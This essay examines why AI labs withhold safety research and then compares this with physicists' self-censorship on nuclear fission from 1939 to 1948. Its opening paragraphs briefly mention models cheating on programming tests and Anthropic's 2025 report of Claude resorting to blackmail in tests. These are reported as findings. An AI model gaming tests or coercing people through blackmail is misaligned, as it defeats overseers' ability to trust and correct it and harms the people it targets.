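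Incentives also explain why some research goes unpublished. The same OpenAI researcher said that the company rewards people more for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. It also encourages safety work that improves capabilities, such as a way to stop a model from cheating on programming tests, and competitors would value those results. If a lab keeps such a technique secret, it protects only its own customers.

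Apart from the risk of misuse, labs have a reason to withhold findings that make their own models look bad. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in some tests, much of the coverage made Claude look uniquely sinister, although other companies' models could behave the same way. Publishing such an unflattering result was evidence of a safety motive, but the reaction gave other labs a reason to keep quiet. A former OpenAI policy researcher described a related pressure, saying that it had become much harder to publish on a problem without also offering a solution.

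Anthropic researchers have given a more favourable account of their own company. One said that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Another employee had said earlier that Anthropic published safety research, though not all of it, even when this hurt the company commercially. These remarks were made privately, mostly by unnamed people, so they are better evidence that such pressures exist than of how often they determine whether research is published.

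Companies can treat safety knowledge as a trade secret. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that developers of self-driving cars held back crash data partly because they saw that knowledge as a competitive advantage.

A lab that feared only misuse could still share sensitive safety research privately with its rivals. Several labs have agreed to exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If they regularly shared techniques that customers would pay for, that would be strong evidence against a commercial motive for withholding research. But the full agreement is not public, and outsiders can't see what the labs exchange.

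## How physicists censored themselves over nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1939, when uranium began to look like a possible explosive, nuclear physicists tried to keep dangerous results from the public while still sharing them with one another. The attempt failed within weeks. A second attempt, in 1940, lasted through the war, although journals took part voluntarily.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, which are uncharged particles, could turn uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Fission gives off a great deal of energy. If it also gives off neutrons, these can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. The reaction continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If each caused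 two, a single fission would lead to more than a million in the twentieth round.

### Szilard's early warnings

Physicists in the 1930s routinely published their work on radioactivity. In 1934 Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie in Paris, and Enrico Fermi in Italy, found ways to make ordinary elements radioactive and published their methods. Leo Szilard had been wondering since 1933 whether some element might give off two particles when struck by one. In 1935 he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with people working on nuclear physics in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

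According to Weart, whose history is the fullest account of these events, British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's proposal for secrecy. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the elements he had in mind. Because he patented his ideas, they suspected he wanted money. They also believed that science needs open criticism, so they found secrecy alien. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

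He then nearly gave up on the idea. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because he could not make the process work, according to *The Intellectual Migration*, which prints his reminiscences. He had not yet heard about fission. On 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

### The attempt of spring 1939

By then Szilard was in New York, where Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi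 thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if the danger were real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. The French physicists saw Szilard's letter as one man's private worry and Fermi as a competitor who would publish first if they waited.

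On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000, found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group found the same in a separate experiment. Both groups sent papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, then pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay publication.

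Almost at once they learned that Joliot's group had reported neutrons from fission in the British journal Nature. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept to it, since they could read his results without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took some weeks to make it.

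Szilard and his friends used the time to recruit supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban to ask whether the French would also delay publication. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would still receive the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. The editor of the Physical Review also agreed to help, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could make a bomb or that anyone could keep such important results secret, but he drafted a letter asking his own institute to delay publication. Szilard's group had no authority over the laboratories, but it had persuaded most of those it needed, except the one in Paris.

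### Why Joliot published

Joliot discussed the cable at length with Halban and their colleague Lew Kowarski. They were as alarmed by Hitler as the physicists in New York were, but they expected nuclear power to come long before a bomb, which they thought would require many tons of ordinary uranium. Joliot also believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.

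The French also doubted that the pact would hold. As far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have been more convincing. If the French kept quiet while others published, they could lose the credit, and with it the money they would need to develop nuclear power. Nor did they believe that manuscripts sent privately around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.

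A mistake in a press release made things worse. In February Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons come from uranium. These neutrons appeared seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on 16 March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's work, so it looked to the French as though the important facts were already leaking out in America. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained that Roberts's result was harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and his opinion was "to publish now".

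*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a simpler explanation, suggesting that Joliot refused because the Physical Review had published one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart drew on Joliot's papers and an interview with Kowarski, so his longer list of reasons is more convincing, though much of it comes from what the French remembered years later.

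Money may have mattered more to the three Frenchmen than they remembered. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that they applied for a patent on a nuclear explosive in May 1939. The application already included the sound idea of keeping the material in separate pieces until detonation. They may have thought a bomb was far off, but they wanted the rights to it. The hope of income encouraged them to publish, because credit would help them raise money, whereas it encourages AI companies to keep quiet.

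One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, because any of the groups could publish the secret. Once Joliot had published the number of neutrons, the Americans could not have kept it from Germany by staying silent, and they would have lost credit for their own work. Even a pact that everyone supported would have been fragile. If, for illustration, ten laboratories each had a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 60 percent. OpenAI had the same problem eighty years later, when two students released a model as large as the version of GPT-2 that it was withholding.

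Pegram decided that Columbia should publish, so nobody tested Szilard's theory that Joliot would give in. Szilard thought Pegram had acted on a misunderstanding. Rabi had learned that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and took this as a sign that the news had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how much support Szilard's friends had gathered outside France.

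### What the French paper set off

On 22 April Nature published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in both countries, and possibly in the Soviet Union.

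Silence might have delayed these programmes, but probably not for long. Journals had already reported that uranium splits and releases neutrons when it does. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery in 1939, says it was "common knowledge" that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. Only a few laboratories could do the French experiment in early 1939, so a pact might have gained some months, but it could not have stopped German physicists from wondering about a bomb.

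### Holding papers back one at a time

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America kept publishing much as before. In October, a letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein prompted President Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

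Szilard hoped the committee would take charge of secrecy. He told Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves would sacrifice the most by not publishing, and suggested a special fund to add to their salaries. Nothing came of it. On 27 April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended a committee meeting as an observer, suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

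The government was more secretive about its own meetings. Szilard recalled that Briggs at first wanted to exclude him and Fermi from that meeting because "these matters are secret". The misunderstanding passed, and both men attended.

Szilard had already begun to censor himself. In February he sent the Physical Review a paper with calculations showing that uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, could very probably sustain a chain reaction, and he asked the editor to delay printing it. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he was also bargaining with the government. He planned to publish unless it asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein helped by warning in a letter that the papers "will appear in print unless they are held up", and Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs forwarded the letter to the president. By Szilard's account, this pressure brought about the April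 meeting. Weart presents the delay only as a scientist withholding his own work.

Over the following months, Szilard persuaded others to hold work back too.

| 1940 | Work | Why it mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Szilard's reactor calculations | They made a strong case for a reactor of uranium and graphite | The journal held the paper at Szilard's request |
| April | Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis | It dealt with how uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson held it back, though it was already in proof |
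| Spring | Anderson and Fermi's measurement of carbon | It suggested that graphite would work in a reactor | Fermi kept it back at Pegram's request |
| May | Louis Turner's "Atomic Energy from U238" | It described a way to make a new bomb material | Turner asked the journal to delay it |
| June | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's neptunium paper | It reported the first step of Turner's process | The journal published it |

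Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had found the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, which is unsuitable as an explosive. Turner argued that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element, later named plutonium, that would split easily. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

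McMillan and Abelson, at Berkeley, had meanwhile made neptunium, the element that comes just before plutonium in Turner's process. They did not see the connection with bombs, so they had no reason to withhold their paper, which came out on 15 June. British scientists were furious, and their government lodged an official protest through its embassy, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*.

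German physicists also read the paper, the most revealing one published in 1940, but they made little use of it. Popp and colleagues describe how Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, had considered using neptunium itself in a bomb. The paper showed him that neptunium decays too quickly but turns into a long-lived element, plutonium. In February 1942 a German army report praised the new element as a possible explosive, but the army's uranium project had done no work on it. Physicists then needed a cyclotron to make even traces of plutonium, and Germany had no working one of its own. Nobody there had worked out how a bomb would function either.

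### The Breit committee

Around this time Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a system that could catch such papers. Long conversations with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, had convinced him of the need for secrecy. In 1940 he raised the matter at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. This was in April according to the government's account, or around the beginning of June according to Weart. The council created what became known as the Reference Committee to oversee publication in every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

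When an editor had doubts about a paper, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually posted copies to the members of his subcommittee, who included Wigner, Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor what they had decided. Journals published the harmless papers and held back the sensitive ones, which went only to a small number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The first paper on plutonium, dated January 1941, appeared in 1946.

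The plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but it had several advantages. It came from a member of the National Academy, while the earlier one had come from Szilard, a refugee without a job. Editors did the checking, so they could stop a paper whose authors had never thought about bombs, which Szilard's appeals to individual physicists could not do. The French and British groups that might otherwise have published first had also stopped publishing because of the war. The German army was now overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

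The system depended a good deal on personal trust. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an interview with Weart, Breit recalled that he had described his subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He consulted people who had no official clearance. Szilard had campaigned longest for secrecy, but Breit left him off the committee that finally achieved it because some people were prejudiced against him. Breit also had trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe because somebody senior thought Bethe unreliable.

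In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist agrees with Weart that the physicists censored themselves without government participation. That is right in the sense that no law required anyone to cooperate. But Briggs sat on Breit's subcommittee while chairing the government's uranium committee, so at least one official took part.

The government's account calls the arrangement very successful in preventing publication, but it also says that war work soon absorbed so many physicists that hardly any papers reached the committee. Quist quotes two later remarks by Fermi that show how much his view had changed since "Nuts!" In 1954 Fermi said that discoveries should be public "in ordinary times", but that he had joined Szilard's voluntary censorship because war was approaching. In the other remark, printed in the magazine Physics Today in 1955, after his death, he pointed out, perhaps half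 joking, that secrecy "was started by physicists", not by generals.

### The carbon measurement

Quist thinks the measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was probably the most important result the physicists withheld. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. Physicists express the chance of absorption as a cross-section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron. A smaller cross-section is better, and for carbon they measured it in millibarns.

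In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram then agreed with Szilard, and Fermi gave way.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from the German company Siemens. They placed a source of neutrons inside a sphere of graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread. They then used the formula

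σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Bothe and Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled in graphite before being absorbed, and got about 36 centimetres. From this they calculated that the graphite's absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily its nuclei absorb neutrons, was 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Their result was below that limit but could be wrong by 1 in either direction, so Bothe considered carbon unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, and never got enough of it.

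Weart suggests that publishing the American figure, Fermi's 3.0, might have changed this, and conceivably the course of the war. A physicist who had seen it would have had good reason to suspect that the German graphite was impure. Weart's suggestion is a conjecture about what the Germans would have done, and later research has made it less likely.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the figures in the wartime reports. Physicists on both sides had used a scattering cross-section of about 4 barns, when the right value is about 4.9, which made absorption look about a fifth too high. Even after the correction, the German graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be usable in a reactor.

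| Graphite | Absorption reported at the time (millibarns) | Corrected absorption | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGS/AGX, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American AGOT, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon, modern calculation | | 3.2 | |

Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can make graphite unusable in a reactor. Some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so Bothe did not find it in the ash and concluded that the carbon itself was absorbing the neutrons. Fermi faced the same puzzle that month. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, a company that had analysed the graphite for him, told him the loss would be small.

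Park and colleagues also doubt Fermi's 3.0. It is close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Fermi had used commercial graphite that was far from pure, so his result was probably close only because of experimental errors. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Heisenberg had also predicted 3.0 in 1939, so the Germans already had the number that Pegram wanted to keep from them, though only as a theoretical estimate.

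The Germans also found out about the boron. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, detected it in April 1941, and the German army knew of it when it ruled out graphite in February 1942. The army thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. American manufacturers had an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel. Popp and colleagues agree that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. But they date the choice to May 1940, months before the Siemens test, so the order of the decisions is not entirely clear.

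Weart's conjecture may still be partly right. If Fermi's figure had been published in the summer of 1940, German physicists might have looked for impurities sooner and with more resources. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But the first working reactor, which Fermi built in December 1942, used more than 350,000 kilograms of graphite. Publication could have corrected Bothe's reasoning, but Germany would still have needed cleaner coke to make enough pure graphite.

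### What silence told the Soviet Union

The Americans' silence also kept useful results from people they wanted to help. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 preferred heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon was an unlikely choice. Weart thinks that Anderson and Fermi's figure for carbon could have changed their minds.

The Soviet Union learned from American physicists' papers and later from their absence. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the government to organise military work on atomic energy. Its evidence included numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad. Fourteen months later another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, made a similar appeal because such papers had disappeared.

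Flerov, a Red Army lieutenant, had already failed to persuade colleagues and government officials to resume nuclear research. When he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own research programme, according to a New York Review of Books article that draws on the historian David Holloway.

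He may have been especially alert to the silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, this major result passed without comment. The censorship itself was public. TIME reported that the National Academy and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the Physical Review now came out once a month instead of twice.

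It is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have changed Soviet policy. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, but by then Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a nuclear project, according to Scientific Russia, a science news site.

British and American scientists read German journals in much the same way. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays came out in Germany during the war, many by physicists a bomb project would have needed. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who studied these journals in Britain for the first few years of the war, saw no sign of a crash programme, and there was none. But in 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, warned that one German paper might be a deliberate deception. American physicists could have made their own silence less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work, but by 1942 many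 were too busy with the war to write it.

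## How nuclear secrecy became law after 1940

In early 1940 American physicists kept quiet about uranium because colleagues asked them to. By mid-1942 the US Army was in charge of their research and could limit what they knew as well as what they published. In 1946 Congress passed a law that covered even people who had never worked for the government.

### Oaths, clearances and separate teams

In June 1940, the month Breit's committee began reviewing papers on uranium, President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). It brought civilian scientists into weapons research under Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, and took over the government's uranium committee. Many officers doubted that university scientists, who were used to sharing their results, could keep secrets. According to Quist, convincing them was one of the NDRC's first tasks.

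Members of the NDRC swore an oath of allegiance to the United States and required their staff to do the same. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and key employees needed clearance from the Army or the Navy. The NDRC separated its teams so that people received only the classified information they needed for their tasks. This policy, known as compartmentalisation, could keep results even from the few researchers who still received sensitive papers under Breit's voluntary system.

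Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, often complained about compartmentalisation. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had introduced it well before the Army took over in June 1942, though people have usually blamed the Army. Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's secretary, later thought that such rigid separation had been unnecessary, but that it had probably made the armed services more willing to share their secrets while the scientists were still unproven. Some of the secrecy therefore served to earn the military's trust, whether or not it kept information from Germany.

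General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had another motive for secrecy. He told a hearing in 1954 that if he had shown his leading scientists the whole project, they would "be frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that secrecy on that scale was essential to prevent interference with the command. State secrecy, like company secrecy, can serve several purposes at once. An official can cite the enemy while also protecting a schedule or his own authority.

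Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb. He said it had stopped the Americans from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough of the rare uranium-235 for a weapon. The British, who had not divided up their teams, worked this out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the bomb would most likely have been ready before the invasion of Europe.

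That seems exaggerated. The delay he described was about nine months, and the first test took place in July 1945, so without the delay the bomb would have been ready only in the autumn of 1944, some months after the Normandy landings. But Quist also thinks secrecy probably slowed the work significantly. Briggs did not pass on an early draft of the British report, and Breit was secretive about his own part of the research.

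Scientists sometimes broke the secrecy rules. Szilard testified that visitors from other sites told him things he was not supposed to know, because "we would rather violate rules than slow down our work". He said at least two scientists leaked the results of a Navy pilot plant for enriching uranium. Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested the information they already had, and the Army built a full-sized plant. An Army representative later said the plant had shortened the war by a week.

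### Why the journals shrank

During the war, secrecy seemed to spread well beyond uranium, which the broad remit of Breit's parent committee allowed. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, including work on a half-built 4,900-ton cyclotron. The Physical Review was coming out half as often as before, and other journals were getting thinner.

The Physical Review had been losing twelve issues a year. Reviewers might have caused this by holding back many papers, or physicists might have stopped submitting them because they had left their usual research for war work. The number of papers the journal released after the war points to the second explanation. In March 1946 its editor sent for publication 18 nuclear physics papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld, and many of them fitted into a single issue that April.

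The list of 18 undercounts what the rules suppressed, since it covers only nuclear physics and can't include any papers that physicists never wrote because they expected a refusal. But the reviewers soon had hardly any papers to examine, and TIME blamed the thin journals on a lack of new non-secret research.

A physicist who moved from cosmic rays to radar stopped publishing on cosmic rays, although nobody had declared the subject secret. The effect on readers was much the same as if someone had. The difference mattered more after the war, when people could return to their old research but the rules on atomic energy remained.

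Those rules did spread to some harmless material. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), recounts that from 1943 the government's Office of Censorship included "atom smashing" among the subjects for which it screened American periodicals. Newspapers complied voluntarily. The Manhattan Project's postwar security manual of November 1945 classified even "relatively unimportant administrative matters" at the lowest level.

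The government could hide papers more easily than it could hide the movement of people. Oppenheimer told the Senate he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. So many talented scientists had gathered in such a remote place that their colleagues could guess why. Oppenheimer did not claim in that remark that they knew any technical details.

### The Smyth Report

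Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a technical history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves had commissioned the book, better known as the Smyth Report, in 1944. Its first eight printings sold almost 127,000 copies.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on criteria for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one test of harmlessness:

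- competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
- about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

In the last test, officials were estimating the chance that others would find a result anyway, which is p in the commercial rule. They therefore released a good deal of nuclear physics, much of which had appeared in journals before the war. They left out most of the work on plutonium chemistry, metals and weapon design, which outsiders would have found hard to repeat without rare materials.

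The report also set the limits of what scientists could disclose, since project staff could talk freely about anything in it. In the foreword, Groves wrote that it contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and warned that people who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Publishing it gave the public an account of the bomb and made the remaining secrets easier to protect, because thousands of scientists now had the same guide to what they could say.

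Publishing some information and withholding the rest can also show outsiders where to look. After the first copies had gone out, Groves had a sentence removed from the printed edition. It alluded to how some fission products absorb neutrons and interfere with a reactor. Anyone who compared the two versions could see that he considered the subject sensitive.

### The plutonium papers come out

The Smyth Report soon affected what the Physical Review could publish. Its editor, John Tate, still had two papers on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, that he was sending them for publication with the other withheld papers, and gave Condon a chance to object. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes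 the correspondence.

Condon replied three weeks later that further delay would only harm research. But he was worried about the "spy scare hysteria" and suggested asking Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tate then told Tolman he thought the letters among the papers contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated. He added that it was probably too late to stop them.

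On 4 April Tolman answered that such a paper was the author's property, and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone. He still advised Tate to seek an official opinion, because a paper might break the Espionage Act and a few details might need to be removed for national security. It is unclear whether Tate took this advice, but the plutonium papers appeared in the April issue, more than five years after Seaborg's team had submitted the first.

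This secrecy was temporary, as Breit had expected. The authors agreed to publish and the editor decided when, without needing any official's permission. All three men still acted as though getting permission might be wise, and within months Congress required it by law for information of this kind.

### Restricted Data

Wellerstein's later history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), calls that secrecy "always contested". Officials and scientists first adopted it out of fear of Nazi Germany, but the government easily adapted it to new enemies. In the autumn of 1945, the rules that would replace the wartime ones were far from settled.

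In October, two members of Congress introduced the first bill on the War Department's behalf. It would have given the military a large role and imposed strict security rules. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition, and the bill failed. In December, Senator Brien McMahon proposed leaving basic research free and restricting only "related technical information". Some former Manhattan Project scientists doubted that secrecy was worth much. They argued that Soviet scientists could discover the same facts themselves, so secrecy would gain America only a little time and would slow its own research.

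McMahon's distinction was hard to apply. One witness told the Senate that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control. Wellerstein's history makes it plausible that the system could have turned out differently, though this was more likely before the spy scandal than after it.

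The final law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge, as opponents of military control had wanted, but it dropped McMahon's exemption for basic science. Restricted Data now meant "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming the country's defence and security.

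| Question | Voluntary system, 1940 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Authors, editors and Breit's subcommittee | Congress defines what is secret; the Commission can release it |
| What is covered? | Papers on uranium that reviewers consider sensitive | All data on atomic weapons, the material for them and its use for power |
| What enforces it? | Willingness to cooperate | Background checks, fines, prison and, in extreme cases, death |
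| When does it end? | After the danger has passed, with the original dates on the papers | When the Commission decides that publication is safe |

Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data, however, is secret as soon as someone creates it and stays secret until officials act to release it, a doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified". In practice, someone in government still has to notice the information and judge whether it fits the definition of Restricted Data.

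The Act's penalties for disclosure varied. The death penalty required an intent to injure the United States and a recommendation from the jury. Someone who merely had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the country, or to help a foreign one, faced up to ten years in prison. Under the Act, the Commission also had to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas, and could not add restrictions on publication to research contracts beyond those in the law. But organisations that took those contracts had to keep Restricted Data from anyone who had not passed an FBI investigation and received the Commission's approval.

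Commercial interest later helped to loosen the system. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. In 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act and let the Commission release data that posed no "undue risk", a less demanding test than before. From 1955 companies could also apply for permits to see secret data on civilian uses, though this data did not necessarily become public.

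Neither Act said plainly whether "all data" included the ideas of private citizens. Quist treats it as settled that it did, and says a person could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. Wellerstein thinks the 1946 law was vague about this. The question arose almost at once, because nine scientists in Philadelphia had already worked out part of a bomb design.

### The Philadelphia book

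In the autumn of 1945, five teachers and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the atomic bomb worked. They had spent the war working on radar, so they knew no bomb project secrets. Led by the physicist William Stephens, they combined the Smyth Report with prewar papers and turned their notes into a book. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could work out what the government was trying to hide.

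Chapter 11 went furthest. Smyth had mentioned only the obvious way to set off a bomb, by firing one piece of uranium into another. The Philadelphia group also suggested squeezing the material from all sides until it was dense enough to explode. They didn't know that the Nagasaki bomb had used this method, called implosion, or that the government considered even the word secret.

Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, consulted two experts, who warned that parts of the book were probably classified. The scientists denounced censorship at a press conference but then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, saw that asking the scientists to delete the passage on implosion would confirm that it was right. He recommended saying only that the book did not involve any of the project's work.

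Groves's office didn't follow this advice. William Hutchinson, the head of declassification, went to Philadelphia and accused the scientists of having seen secret reports. He asked how they knew the rate at which the government produced plutonium. Stephens said the figure came from Niels Bohr, in the New York Times, and that the word "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary.

Stephens and his colleagues offered to rewrite the passage, which satisfied Hutchinson, but Groves wanted it removed. If they refused, the War Department would tell their publisher that it objected to the book. They agreed to cut the passage if Groves wrote a letter stating that nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. The department approved the book, but Groves declined to write the letter.

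The Atomic Energy Act had become law by then, and the new Commission reopened the matter in 1947. William Parsons, a naval officer who had helped build the bomb, warned it that the original chapter broke the law. He suspected the scientists of testing their guesses on former Los Alamos staff, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no proof of this, but an insider's chance remark could have helped them, so the book is imperfect evidence of what outsiders could deduce on their own.

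If the passage was Restricted Data, the Commission also had to recover 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript the authors had already sent out. McGraw-Hill had apparently lost the list of recipients, so an FBI agent asked Stephens to write one from memory. Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people on it.

The book finally came out in late 1948, with chapter 11 stopping short of bomb design. By then the book was out of date, and hardly anyone noticed it. Even so, Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a student, had to defend his part in it at a security clearance hearing.

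The government never took the authors to court. It got its way because they had asked for its opinion, their publisher was nervous, and physicists who wanted to work in the field had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the Commission. Wellerstein suggests that they could probably have published the book in early 1946 without penalty if they had not submitted it. Implosion stayed secret until 1951, when the government released the idea as evidence in the espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. By then, the Soviet Union had already shown that it had mastered the technique.

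### The Progressive case

For three decades, almost everyone complied when the government asked them to keep quiet about nuclear weapons. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe in Scientific American. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, at the Commission's request, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges.

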